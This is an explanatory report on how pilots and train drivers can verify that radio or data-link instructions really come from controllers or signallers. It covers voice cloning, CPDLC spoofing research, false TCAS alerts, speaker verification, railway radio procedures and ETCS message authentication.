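Andrew Logan, an audio engineer and aviation journalist, warned about cloned controller voices in a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2025. In *Voice Cloning Air Traffic Control*, Logan (2025) claimed that people can now make convincing copies of controllers' voices with consumer devices and public tools. He argued that aircraft radio increases the risk of impersonation because it has low sound quality and no authentication.

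Logan considered aircraft most vulnerable at runway crossings and in low visibility. AIN's *DEF CON Talk Warns of ATC Voice Cloning 'Nightmare'* describes one of his examples, in which a false controller tells a waiting aircraft to cross directly in front of landing traffic. A false clearance to cross is dangerous because it takes the crew out of a safe position. In clear weather they can look for an approaching aircraft before they move, but in fog they may not see it, and the tower may not see them. Logan's attacks were simulations, so they do not show how often a working crew would obey.

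The safeguards he discussed were TCAS, stop bars and guided runway lighting. The lights fit his example better, because a red stop bar would directly contradict the false clearance, whereas TCAS would be little help to an aircraft taxiing into the path of another that is about to land. At an airport without stop bars or status lights, crews would have to rely on what they can see and on how quickly the controller reacts.

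The earlier cases support the more sceptical view that impersonating a controller never required mimicking a real controller's voice, and that existing checks caught the people who tried. The Roanoke impostor became convincing by learning phraseology. The Melbourne impostor got a 737 to go around using his own voice. Pilots from abroad would rarely know the controller's voice anyway. Police in Melbourne called the existing security measures "robust".

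This view is right about the past but less reassuring than it sounds. The checks in Melbourne identified the false go-around but did not prevent it. Other false orders may have gone unnoticed, although one that caused serious harm would probably have led to an investigation. A more careful impostor might also leave fewer clues than most of the known ones, who gave orders that made no sense, called repeatedly over weeks or, in Berlin, spoke to a police helicopter.

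A correction from the real controller, radar or an order that did not fit the situation usually exposed the impostor, and a cloned voice defeats none of these. But it removes the warning that a strange voice or manner gives, which may have helped the El Al crews, and it could make a correction harder to follow. When a controller disowns an impostor's order, the crew can normally hear that two different people are speaking. With a good clone, they would hear what seems to be one person giving an order and then denying it. Listening studies suggest that many people would accept the two voices as the same, but nobody appears to have tested pilots in this situation. A crew holding short of a runway could resolve the contradiction by staying where they are, but a crew on final approach would have to choose which instruction to follow.

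### The false alerts near Washington

A safeguard that is independent of the voice channel can still be wrong. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport received alerts from their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) about aircraft that did not exist, and pilots manoeuvred to avoid them. FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025) reports that one crew, at roughly 1,200 feet, told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us". The false alerts came a month after a real collision at the same airport.

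The official explanation is interference from equipment for detecting or stopping drones. Two senior members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) described it in a letter based on an FAA briefing. They wrote that TCAS issued ten false resolution advisories during the first week of March and three aircraft went around. The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system within certain limits, but found that the Secret Service had exceeded them and had not told the FAA it was switching the system on.

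Senator Ted Cruz similarly told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had inadvertently caused the alerts by testing counter-drone technology despite an FAA warning, according to Fortune (2025). The Secret Service denied to FLYING that it had tested any drone system in the Washington area on 1 March, but this does not rule out its having used the system against a suspected drone. House members asked in their letter whether the system was being tested or used against a suspected drone.

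Security researchers have since proposed that the alerts came from a deliberate attack. They studied public flight data and radio communications, and argue that the pattern fits someone on the ground transmitting signals that imitate an aircraft's. TCAS cannot authenticate the signals it receives, and official advisories had treated such attacks as possible only in a laboratory. The researchers reproduced the proposed effect in an experiment. They also used the alerts to narrow the transmitter's likely location to 4.3 square kilometres near a restricted zone.

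The experiment shows that an attack could have caused such alerts, but not that one did. The location fits either explanation, since a government counter-drone system would also transmit from the ground, quite possibly near a restricted zone. The FAA's explanation is the stronger of the two because it rests on the agency's own measurements and identifies a particular system. But the public knows of those measurements mainly through politicians' accounts, and the letter does not explain how the interference came to look like aircraft. Nearly a year later, Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, still attributed the alerts to counter-drone testing, citing the FAA and Cruz.

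Either explanation means that a radio signal from the ground can make TCAS order a manoeuvre when no other aircraft is there. The system still offers some protection against a false controller. Somebody who wanted to steer two aircraft into each other by voice would also have to stop TCAS from warning the crews, and the Washington alerts were false alarms, not missed warnings. The greater danger may be that false alarms lead pilots to hesitate. At the end of that month, a Delta crew leaving the same airport still followed a resolution advisory about a group of air force jets before asking the controller whether there had really been an aircraft about 500 feet below them.

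## Can aircraft radio and data links prove who sent an instruction?

Civil aircraft radio is analogue. The controller's transmitter varies a radio wave in step with the voice, and every receiver on the frequency turns the wave back into sound. The signal has no field for a sender's name, a timestamp or an authentication code, so crews depend on the real controller, radar and their own judgement to detect a false order.

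Engineers have worked on this problem for about 20 years. Some proposals keep the analogue voice and add evidence of its source, so existing radios still work. Others send instructions over a data link, where a computer could check a code before the pilot reads the message. Today's data links carry the text without that check.

### A mark hidden in the voice

A watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a sound, which listeners barely notice but a decoder can read as a short string of data. Equipment in the tower would mark the controller's speech, and a decoder in the cockpit would show the crew whether the mark was valid. An aircraft without a decoder would play the speech as usual. *Speaker Authorization for Air Traffic Control Security* (Trnka, Darjaa and colleagues, 2021) lists watermarking among several earlier attempts to secure aircraft radio, and cites a 2005 report on it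 from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

The simplest mark would be a fixed name for the station, but an impostor could copy and reuse it, as with a fixed password. A digital signature that covers the current time would prevent this. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and the mark has to carry all of them before the speaker stops talking.

Hofbauer, Kubin and Kleijn tested a watermark intended for aircraft radio in *Speech Watermarking for Analog Flat-Fading Bandpass Channels* (2009). They hid the data in parts of speech that have no pitch, such as "s" and "f" sounds, and reported a rate of 450 bits per second. At that rate, the signature alone would take:

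512 bits ÷ 450 bits per second ≈ 1.1 seconds

Trnka and colleagues say transmissions typically last 2 to 5 seconds, so the signature would fit. But the mark also has to carry the time and the station's identity, which might add 64 bits. A single wrong bit makes a signature fail, so the sender would need extra bits to correct errors. If these doubled the total to 1,152 bits, the mark would take about 2.6 seconds, which is too long for the shortest transmissions.

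Newer signatures would take much longer to send. Quantum computers could eventually break the signatures in common use, so NIST published a main replacement standard in 2024. The shortest signature in that standard is 19,360 bits long, which would take 43 seconds at the same rate.

A signature normally covers the exact bits of a message, but analogue speech has no bits to sign, and noise alters it on the way. A signature on the time and the station's name would prove that the tower was transmitting at that moment, but not that it spoke those words.

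Bretheim found a related limit in signed navigation beacons. A signature does not stop someone from receiving a genuine signal and immediately retransmitting it. This is serious for navigation because a delayed or redirected signal can give an aircraft the wrong position. It matters less for speech because a relayed clearance is still in the controller's own words and names the aircraft it is for.

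No civil air traffic service appears to have adopted watermarking for this purpose. Equipment is probably a bigger obstacle than the data rate. Thousands of aircraft would need certified decoders, and a missing mark would not be evidence of an impostor until every tower sent them. Bretheim, who wanted aviation to build security into its new digital radios from the start, warned that the cost of a second industry-wide upgrade would be "staggering".

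### Authentication data beside the speech

Another option is to leave the audio unchanged and send authentication data separately. *Air Traffic Control (ATC) Radio Communications Authentication* (2021), a patent application published by the European Patent Office, describes an aircraft that receives a controller's speech and, at almost the same time, authentication data from the same facility. Onboard equipment uses the data to check the speech.

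The application's subject codes include digital signatures, certificates and speech-to-text software, which suggests a way to authenticate the words themselves. The tower could sign a written version of the clearance, and the aircraft could compare it with its own transcript of what the crew heard. An impostor with a perfect voice clone would still lack the tower's private key. But the aircraft would need to transcribe speech accurately over a noisy radio, and each error could cast doubt on a genuine order.

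The idea was not new in 2021. The patent office's search report marks two earlier applications, from 2008 and 2019, as particularly relevant. A patent application does not require a working trial, and no test results for this design appear to be public. Airlines also have little reason to pay for a data channel that only authenticates the voice, because an aircraft that can receive signed data from the tower could receive the whole instruction that way.

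### Recognising the transmitter

No two radio transmitters behave identically, even if they are the same model, because small differences between components affect the signal. In radio fingerprinting, software learns these differences and uses them to judge whether a later transmission came from a known transmitter. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* includes this technique among the defences against cloned controller voices. It does not analyse the voice, so a more convincing clone does not help an impostor pass the check.

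This approach is attractive because it doesn't require modifying the transmitter. But the features that the software learns can change as a radio warms up, ages or is repaired, and the receiver and the path through the air also affect the signal. Every replacement radio would have to be added to the records before its first use, or its signal would look like an impostor's.

The receiver's location also matters. A monitoring station near a tower would need to recognise only a few transmitters, but it could miss an impostor whose signal reaches only the aircraft. Equipment on the aircraft would pick up whatever the crew heard, but it would need up-to-date fingerprints for every station along the route. In both cases the method identifies the radio and not the speaker, so anyone using a genuine tower's transmitter would pass. Results from a working air traffic frequency do not appear to be public,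 so it is hard to estimate how often the method would be wrong.

### The European prototype

The best-documented attempt to check the voice itself came from SATIE, an EU-funded airport security project for which Trnka and colleagues built a speaker check. They were motivated partly by a 2005 incident in which someone broke into the radio frequency near Reagan National Airport in Washington and told an airliner to divert from its landing. This also confused the crews of two other aircraft about to land.

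The software checks whether the voice belongs to anyone on a list of people who may use the frequency at that time, without trying to name the speaker. Air traffic staff told the team that this list usually has no more than 20 people. A neural network turns each transmission into numbers that describe the voice. The software compares these with a stored set for each person on the list and takes the best match. If that match falls below a threshold, the software treats the speaker as unauthorised.

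Longer lists make the task harder because an impostor needs to resemble only one person on the list. The team measured this with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly rejects genuine speakers as often as it wrongly accepts impostors.

| People on the list | Equal error rate, ordinary recordings | Equal error rate, radio speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
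| 10 | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 8.6% |

The two columns come from different sets of speakers, so radio quality does not explain the whole gap. A separate test better isolated the effect of radio quality. Software trained only on clean speech had an error rate of 1.5% on clean recordings and 5.9% on the same kind of speech sent over a radio. Adding radio speech to the training data reduced the 5.9% rate to 2.6%.

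The team had no suitable collection of real air traffic recordings, so they played existing recordings through a pair of handheld radios on a different band. They considered the distortion similar to that of aircraft radio. But the speech was not controllers' phraseology, and the tests did not include synthetic voices. A clone imitates a particular person, so if that person was on the list, it would probably score much better than the human strangers in these tests.

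Trnka and colleagues concluded that the performance met current expectations for real air traffic management, which seems optimistic for a check that works alone. With 20 people on the list, an error rate of 7.6% means doubting 76 of every 1,000 genuine transmissions. If a frequency carried 150 transmissions an hour, staff would get about 11 false alarms an hour. The team called the radio error rates relatively high, attributed them to the small amount of radio training data, and expected more data to help.

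The speaker check was only one part of a larger system called TraMICS, which also examines the traffic and combines alerts from both sources into a single indicator of how secure the situation is. Earlier work by some of the same researchers paired speech analysis with conformance monitoring, which checks whether aircraft are doing what controllers have cleared them to do.

Waiting for both the speaker check and the traffic check to raise an alert can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the traffic check wrongly raised an alert for 2% of transmissions, and its errors were independent of the speaker check's. Both would then raise a false alert for only about 0.15% of transmissions, or 3 in 2,000. However, staff who waited for both alerts would miss more impostors, including any whose order had not yet changed an aircraft's path. The traffic check should remain useful for longer as AI voices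 improve, because a cloned voice doesn't hide an aircraft leaving its cleared route.

SATIE's developers had expected to validate the system at airports and simulators, but the COVID-19 pandemic restricted access. No air traffic service appears to use the speaker check in daily operations. Its error rates are one obstacle. The check would also require someone to collect and protect voice samples from the pilots and controllers on each frequency, and a crew visiting a country for the first time might not have provided any.

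### Instructions as text

Controller–Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) replaces many spoken instructions with text. The aircraft first logs on to a control centre, which matches it to a flight plan. To change the aircraft's altitude, the controller chooses a standard message and fills in the number. The message appears on a cockpit display, and the pilot answers with a standard reply such as "WILCO", meaning "will comply", or "UNABLE". CPDLC can also carry heading changes, frequency changes and free text.

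With text, the crew cannot mishear "five thousand" as "six thousand", and they can read the message again. Text also reduces traffic on voice frequencies, which are extremely busy at peak times according to *You talkin' to me?* by Smailes, Moser and colleagues. Over oceans, where ordinary voice radio does not reach, text is often the main way to give an instruction.

But text alone does not prove who sent it, because anyone who knows the format and the flight number can write a correct message. Data links commonly add a checksum, a number calculated from the message that reveals accidental damage. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who writes a false message can calculate the right checksum for it. Smailes and colleagues found that neither CPDLC nor the radio links that carry it have built-in security.

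Most of the known voice impostors were exposed because the real controller could hear them, and moving to text also removes that protection. Other crews do not see an aircraft's text messages either. Smailes and colleagues identified an attack that could take over an aircraft's text link without alerting the real controller. But an impostor on a data link has to complete a longer technical exchange than one on a voice radio, which takes much more expertise.

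The same researchers proposed three countermeasures of differing complexity, including logical checks and a full system of certificates. They also estimated how far each could work without changing the underlying protocol, which matters because a protocol change means changing aircraft and ground stations in many countries.

### The 2026 tests

Researchers who demonstrate attacks on aviation radio have often been told that the attacks would not work on real equipment. *Building an Avionics Laboratory for Cybersecurity Testing* (Strohmeier, Granger and colleagues, 2022) lists typical responses from aviation experts and academic reviewers, including that an attack "cannot be done in a real aircraft" and that redundancy or some unexplained feature of the equipment would prevent it.

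Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs*, addressed the first of these objections for CPDLC. They worked with avionics manufacturers and air traffic control organisations to build a complete test environment. It included certifiable aircraft hardware from Universal Avionics, and the researchers wrote their own software to simulate a ground station.

Researchers found that a false ground station could take over the Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) link between controller and pilot and issue false flight instructions. Other attacks could disable CPDLC for every aircraft within radio range. CPDLC has no encryption, and the researchers say the main barrier to misuse is its complexity and obscurity. They presented the work in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, where it won an award.

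The experiment is strong evidence that avionics of this type will accept false messages. It is weaker evidence that such messages would cause accidents, because a laboratory has no controller to notice an aircraft leaving its route and no crew to question a descent towards a mountain. The objection about redundancy is therefore only partly answered. Ziazi and colleagues argue that a false station is most dangerous when pilots have a high workload or other communications are poor. These checks also work least well in those conditions.

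On 7 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory titled "CPDLC over ATN-B1 Vulnerabilities" (CISA, 2026), which covers the version of CPDLC used mainly in continental Europe. A summary in viry.cz's *CVE-2025-71409* lists five weaknesses. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-71409* (2026) attributes the first to a lack of authentication that could lead to misleading clearances, and rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-71412* (2026) gives the same score to false emergency or status messages, which could cause confusion and send help to the wrong place.

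Despite these scores, the official record describes the weaknesses as "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting", because an attack requires very specific conditions. The agency and the researchers agree that false messages are technically possible, but they emphasise different risks.

| Question | Ziazi and colleagues | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Can false instructions get through? | Yes, as shown with certifiable avionics | Yes, in a laboratory |
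| How great is the risk in service? | Substantial, especially with busy pilots or poor communications | Exploitation is unlikely |
| What could happen? | Fake flight instructions, or loss of CPDLC for all aircraft in range | No unsafe aircraft condition, but smaller safety margins |
| How urgent is a remedy? | Security standards need urgent attention | The advisory offers no technical fix |

The two judgements are partly compatible, since an unlikely event can still be a substantial threat if its consequences are serious enough. Neither side gives a probability. CISA's view is reasonable for the kind of hoaxer aviation has faced so far, because voice radio is a much easier target. The record also lists no known exploitation.

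It is less reassuring about a capable state or a well-funded group. CISA used almost exactly the same sentence in its January 2025 advisory on the collision-avoidance system TCAS, so it looks more like standard wording than a detailed estimate for CPDLC. Complexity is also a poor long-term defence, particularly now that AI coding tools can help people with little background in a subject write specialised software, as the reconstructed cockpit recording showed.

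Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office reached a conclusion closer to the researchers'. Their report *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published on 21 September 2026, found that text-based aircraft communications are vulnerable to interception and false messages because of limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design. The report's examples include false cancellations of clearances and a false message that could lead to an unsafe flight.

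GAO found that the FAA had not completed its assessments of radio threats and how to mitigate them, and that its joint work with other bodies fully met only two of eight good practices. GAO made nine recommendations to the FAA on managing radio threats, cooperating with other organisations and securing communication applications. It wants the FAA to develop and carry out a plan for stronger authentication and data protection. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine on the FAA's behalf.

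Even with agreement, funding is an obstacle. In GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), FAA officials cite budget constraints as a key reason they lack continuous monitoring, although suitable tools exist. Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden blamed the FAA for failing to require secure communications. His criticism points to a problem that monitoring would not solve, because airlines and ground station operators each gain little from installing authentication until the other can use it.

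### Links that authenticate both ends

In the longer term, aviation plans to move data communications to a network based on internet protocols. One of the network's radio links is the L-band Digital Aeronautical Communications System (LDACS), a ground-based system that works rather like a mobile phone network for aircraft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes LDACS as part of a broader shift in flight communications and considers security essential to the system.

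The internet-protocol network uses a version of the security method that protects websites, in which both sides must prove their identity. When an aircraft connects, each side sends a newly chosen number, which makes a recording of an earlier connection useless. The ground system signs the numbers and sends its certificate. The aircraft checks the signature and certificate, then proves its own identity in the same way.

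During this exchange, the two sides also agree on a temporary shared key, which they use to attach a short authentication code to every later message. If anyone alters an altitude in transit, the code no longer matches and the receiving computer rejects the message. Full signatures are needed only when the connection starts, so their length is far less of a problem than it would be for a mark hidden in speech.

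LDACS can protect the radio link between the aircraft and the ground station. This proves that the aircraft has reached a genuine radio network, but the message may have travelled a long way over other networks before reaching the station. Protection at the network layer, between the aircraft and the control centre's own computer, covers the whole journey and can prove where the instruction came from. The radio layer is still useful alongside it because it can keep strangers off the link.

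Engineers have not settled on how LDACS devices should prove their identity. A recent proposal uses physical unclonable functions, circuits whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences. A ground station could send a challenge and compare the response with the one expected from that aircraft's circuit, so the aircraft would not need to store an ordinary key. Spalas (2026), in *Evaluating Future Air Traffic Management Security*, argues that sophisticated models can learn to predict the responses, which would let an attacker impersonate the aircraft. The circuits also age, and an unstable response could lock out a genuine aircraft.

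Spalas recommends the established system of certificates instead. It has a better record, but quantum computers threaten the signatures that most certificates now use, so a system that has to last for decades needs a way to replace those signatures. It also needs an issuer, and Markel (2025), in *Securing Aviation Communications*, proposes that the FAA issue certificates for aircraft and control stations and keep a national database of valid ones. This would suit domestic flights, but when a jet arrives from Tokyo, its crew and American controllers would need to trust each other's certificates. National authorities therefore have to recognise one another's certificates and quickly share which ones have been cancelled.

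Even a perfect certificate system would not prove who was typing in the control centre, or whether they had authority over the aircraft. In the disputed airspace over the Horn of Africa, certificates would help only if they stated which centre was responsible for which area and the issuing body had decided whose claim to accept.

### What happens when a crew goes back to voice

Pilots already check text messages by voice. In a case from AIN's *Honeywell Debunks Reports of Bogus CPDLC Messages* (2017), the crew of a Gulfstream business jet saw a message that appeared to tell them to descend. They asked by voice whether the controllers had sent it, and the controllers said they had not. Honeywell, which made the aircraft's flight management system, said the system itself had generated the message, which was meant for the controllers, and that no hacking had occurred. Honeywell had not found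 the underlying cause. The voice channel could not prove who was answering, but the crew's check worked because the real controllers could hear the question.

Crews also return to voice when the data link fails, and most failures are not attacks. NBAA (2025), the US association for business aviation, passed on an FAA warning that gaps in coverage below 16,000 feet could interrupt messages, mainly for small propeller aircraft. A crew that loses the link therefore has little reason to suspect an attack, even when there is one. NIST's *CVE-2025-71410* describes a weakness that an attacker could use to end CPDLC sessions, which would force crews back to voice and give controllers more work.

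Authentication does not solve this problem. Bretheim observed that it turns deliberate intrusion into a denial of service, so an attacker can still block genuine messages but cannot replace them with false ones. This is a major improvement while the crew stays on the data link. If they switch to ordinary radio, they lose proof of identity when the controller is busier and a familiar voice might reassure them.

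The air-mobility survey recommends a fixed policy that the aircraft holds when voice and data instructions disagree. The survey is mainly about highly automated aircraft, but the principle could help ordinary crews too. For example, a pilot in cruise with a signed clearance to stay at 35,000 feet could keep to it while questioning a spoken order to descend. The policy is less suitable close to the ground, where the last authenticated clearance may be out of date within seconds and a real controller may need to override it at once.

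Urgent instructions will probably remain on voice even after authenticated data links become common, because writing, sending and answering a text takes time. Controllers generally use CPDLC for instructions that can wait a little. At the height where the 737 at Melbourne received its false order, a genuine order to go around would also come by voice, whatever data link the aircraft had.

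## How does a train driver know that an order comes from the signaller?

A train driver who doubts an order can usually stay put while checking it, which a pilot in flight cannot do. This matters most when a fault keeps a signal at red. The signaller, who controls train movements over a stretch of line, can authorise the driver to pass it. The order bypasses the equipment that normally keeps trains apart, so a false one could send the train into a section of track occupied by another train.

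The EU's operating rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/773* (2019), require a slow, formal exchange for this order. A driver who has no authority to move at the expected time, and does not know why, must contact the signaller. The driver states the train's running number and location. The signaller replies with the running number and the name of the control area or signal box, and neither has to give a personal name.

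Before ordering a train to pass the point where its permission to move ends, the signaller checks the route and any speed restrictions. The order follows a standard form, European Instruction 1. The signaller announces the form, and the driver confirms they are ready to receive it. The form includes the signaller's location, the train it applies to and a unique identifier that the signaller supplies. If the driver has to write the order down, the train should normally be standing still. The driver then reads the order back, and the signaller answers "correct" or "error". Before moving, the driver must check that the order is for this train at this place.

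The identifier prevents confusion between orders. To cancel a written order, the signaller must normally issue a separate instruction that quotes the order's identifier. But the identifier does not authenticate the signaller, because the driver has no list of valid identifiers to compare it with. The forms are also numbered, with 1 to 20 used for Europe-wide forms and numbers from 21 used for national ones. In Banedanmark's *Operational Rules for fjernbane* (2024), form 21 is the Danish authorisation to move backwards.

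These rules are mainly meant to prevent mix-ups. Signallers are responsible for ensuring that they are talking to the right driver, particularly where control areas overlap, but the rules do not explicitly require drivers to check the signaller in turn. In Britain, RSSB's *Communications manual* (2017) lists authorising a driver to pass a signal at danger as a high-risk activity and provides cue cards, scripts and examples of good practice for such activities. It also covers assertiveness and how to challenge a colleague, which would help a driver question an order that seems odd.

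### The American procedure

In US rules, a "mandatory directive" is any movement authority or speed restriction that affects a railroad operation, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Communications* (2011). Under the current radio procedure, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, the dispatcher (the American counterpart of the signaller) first calls the crew and announces that a directive is coming. The employee who will write it down then gives their name, identification and location. Nobody may write down a directive while operating the controls of a moving train.

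The employee receiving a directive writes it down and immediately repeats all of it. The dispatcher verifies the repetition, then gives the time and the name of the employee authorised by the railroad to issue directives. The receiving employee repeats these too. An incomplete directive is treated as if it had not been sent. Before the train moves, the conductor and the engineer (the driver) must each have a written copy and make sure that everyone responsible for operating the train understands it.

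| Step | EU rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes contact | The driver, if an expected authority does not arrive | The dispatcher, to announce a directive |
| How the train identifies itself | Running number and location | Railroad and train number; the person copying also gives their name and location |
| How the sender identifies themselves | Control area or signal box | Railroad and office, then the name of the authorised employee |
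| Written copy | Where the instruction requires it, normally at a standstill | Always, with copies for both conductor and engineer |
| What labels the order | A unique identifier | The time and the authorised employee's name |

The American procedure comes closer to checking authority, because the crew hears the name of someone entitled to give the order. On the European form, the issuer's identity is optional. But a name that people say on the radio every day is weak proof of who is speaking. The American crew's second copy may be more useful, since it gives another person the chance to notice that an order makes no sense, whereas many European trains have only one person in the cab.

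American railroad employees must also ask for proper identification if the station that answers them does not give it, according to FindLaw's *Initiating a radio transmission*. Staff have not always followed such rules. A notice in the Federal Register (1997) listed failures to identify stations properly and to repeat track authorities among the problems with railroad radio. This evidence is old, but staff are surely still tempted to shorten routine exchanges.

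On many lines, equipment in the track shows the signaller which sections trains occupy, so the signaller has another chance to catch a false order. A signaller who learns that a train has passed the end of its authority without permission must act immediately to stop it. As with radar in aviation, this evidence appears only after the train has started to move.

### What a registered radio adds

Many European railways carry these conversations on GSM-R, a digital radio system based on 2G mobile telephony. Britain completed its national GSM-R network for voice in 2014, according to *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017).

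A GSM-R radio must pass a challenge-and-response check to join the network. The network sends a random number, and the radio's SIM card combines it with a secret key and returns the result. The network does the same calculation and admits the radio if the results match. This is device authentication, which analogue aircraft radio lacks.

The driver also registers a "functional number" that identifies the train, so a signaller can call the train without knowing which radio is on board. If another radio has already registered the number, the system alerts the driver, who checks the number and then normally tries to call the other user. When the driver calls the signaller, the network can use the train's location to connect the call to whoever is responsible for that stretch of line.

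Because of this routing, a call the driver makes is better evidence that an order comes from the signaller than a call the driver receives. Much as in a call-back, the driver relies on the network's record of who controls the area, not on a caller's claim. The European procedure for a signal stuck at red has this advantage when the driver makes the first call. A driver who receives an unexpected call offering permission to proceed could gain the same protection by hanging up and calling the signaller, though this would cause a short delay.

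GSM-R also has a dedicated emergency call that takes priority over ordinary calls. Under the EU rules, a driver who receives one must assume there is danger and immediately slow down enough to be able to stop within the clear track they can see. A driver ordered to stop may not restart until the signaller authorises it. Staff need not read back emergency messages.

None of this proves who is speaking. The functional number describes a train's job, and the driver enters it, so it would look the same if a stranger were in the cab. Likewise, a call from a registered control-room telephone does not prove that the caller is the signaller on duty. Chothia and colleagues add that the radio never authenticates the network, although the network authenticates the radio.

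The ERTMS Users Group's *Security Concept* (2023), which specialists from the German, Swiss and French railways helped to write, rates the need for integrity in voice connections as "very high". It lists the existing security of voice on GSM-R as none, because the protection is outdated. The group's companion *Threat and Risk Analysis* (2023) postponed its assessment of voice, so voice was among the last channels due for detailed study despite having one of the highest ratings.

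### What FRMCS would change

FRMCS, the planned successor to GSM-R, uses 5G, in which the radio and the network authenticate each other. Along with its random number, the network sends proof that it knows the radio's secret key, and the radio checks this proof before it answers. Encryption is also much stronger. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026) explains that FRMCS also protects data end to end with certificates. The train and the control centre can then check messages without trusting every part of the network between them.

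The international railway association UIC's *Future Railway Mobile Communication System Functional Requirements Specification* (2023) distinguishes a device's identity from its user's role. A device has a subscriber identity once it joins the network and an equipment identity once it logs in to the railway's applications. A functional identity describes what the user is doing, such as driving a particular train or controlling a particular area. The system can then enable only the functions authorised for that role or area.

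This design comes closer to checking authority than GSM-R does. For example, it can prevent a maintenance worker's handset from acting as a signaller's terminal. But the check depends on the railway keeping its record of roles up to date, and anyone using a terminal that a signaller has left logged in would appear to have the signaller's role. The details for voice were also unsettled in October 2023, when the ERTMS Users Group wrote in its concept that the security of FRMCS voice was not yet defined.

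### The emergency stops in Poland

Poland's analogue railway radio includes an emergency command that makes trains within range brake automatically. The command carries no authentication, so the equipment on a train cannot distinguish a signaller's command from a stranger's. False stop commands disrupted Polish railways in August 2023, and the best-known halted about 20 trains near Szczecin on the 25th.

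The trains responded to the command itself, so nobody had to sound like a signaller or persuade a driver. Neither speaker verification nor synthetic speech detection would have helped.

The delays were short, and police soon arrested two men in Białystok, in eastern Poland, though the arrests alone do not show who caused each stop.

The command has no authentication because a signaller or driver who sees an obstruction needs to stop every nearby train at once, including trains whose numbers they don't know. The Polish stops show that this design can protect passengers from collisions while leaving the service easy to disrupt.

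Poland is replacing the analogue radio with GSM-R. Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* reports that the programme covers about 14,000 km of track and costs more than 3 billion zlotys (€710 million). It adds that workers had begun to erect the last mast on the line linking Warsaw with the south, and that the railway had scheduled tests for August 2026. CUPT's *Huge support from the European Funds for improvement of railway safety* (2026), from the Polish body that manages EU transport funding, gives the length as 15,200 km.

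CUPT also claims that the new system's safeguards prevent unauthorised stop signals. This is plausible for the digital network, where emergency calls must come from a registered radio. However, a train remains exposed to unauthorised signals as long as its equipment responds to the analogue command, and trains that use both old and new lines may need that equipment for years. European specialists already consider the security of Poland's new system outdated, but it is still a clear improvement on a command with no authentication.

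### Instructions that computers can check

On some lines, the driver's authority to move arrives as data. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre's computer sends the train a movement authority, which specifies how far the train may go. An on-board computer calculates a safe speed and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. At ETCS Level 2, movement authorities are sent by radio, and small transmitters fixed between the rails, called balises, are used mainly to locate the train.

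Movement authorities sent as data carry a code that authenticates each message. As in aviation's planned data network, the two sides generate the code with a temporary key that they agree on at the start of each connection. On the railway, they derive this key from random numbers and a secret key they already share. Each message also has a timestamp, so an old authority cannot pass as a new one. Spoken authorities have no equivalent of the code or the timestamp.

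Chothia and colleagues found a weakness in the way ETCS calculates these codes. The codes are 64 bits long, so two different messages will occasionally share one by coincidence. For n messages under the same key, the chance of this is roughly:

n² ÷ 2⁶⁵

The chance of such a coincidence reaches about 1% after some 540 million messages. The team showed that the coincidence, combined with other weaknesses, could let someone forge a movement authority. They demonstrated this with messages they had generated themselves, not on a working railway.

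They concluded that there was no immediate danger, because trains exchange little data in short sessions and so use each temporary key for relatively few messages. They estimated that an attacker would have to monitor all the control centres of a UK-sized country for 45 days to have a 1% chance of taking over a train. They proposed several remedies, because the risk would grow if railways used the same connection for larger amounts of data, such as diagnostic reports.

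The ERTMS Users Group is more critical and lists the current security of this connection as "none", with modern encryption to follow. Authentication codes do exist, so the group presumably means they fall short of modern standards. Even so, forging a coded message takes far more effort than speaking a false order.

ETCS also makes an exception for emergency stops. These orders can bypass most of the authentication checks, but only after the train and the control centre have established an authenticated connection. Cancelling an emergency stop requires the normal check. Stopping a train is therefore easier than releasing it, as in the Polish system, but ETCS has more protection against strangers.

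The study by Darowski and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and the Fraunhofer research institute AISEC, covers the whole European system, including ETCS and its radio links. They built a model of its components and scored each attack by its difficulty and the worst damage it could cause. The model contained 191 risks. They then recalculated the scores with different protections in place:

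| Protections in the model | "Very high" risks, all ETCS levels | "Very high" risks, level 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory protections | 68 | 35 |
| Plus optional ones in the standards, including FRMCS | 48 | 25 |
| Plus further proposals from researchers | 27 | 9 |

Many of the most serious risks came from GSM-R and from balises, whose messages are not authenticated. Switching entirely to level 2 reduced the risks most, because trains would no longer rely on balises for permission to move. The nine risks that remained with every protection in place involved jamming or overloading the system, which would disrupt services but not give a train false permission to move.

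The figures are useful for comparing protections but do not measure how likely an accident is. Several risks in the model can share one cause, and the scores depend on the team's judgement of how hard each attack would be. The model also omits voice, so it does not cover how far a false spoken order could undermine the automatic system.

### When the automatic system fails

Under ETCS, missing information is a reason to stop. If the train loses contact with the control centre or cannot read a balise, it may brake and then have no valid authority to continue. Stopping is safe at first, but the train cannot stay there indefinitely, particularly if it is full of passengers or in a tunnel.

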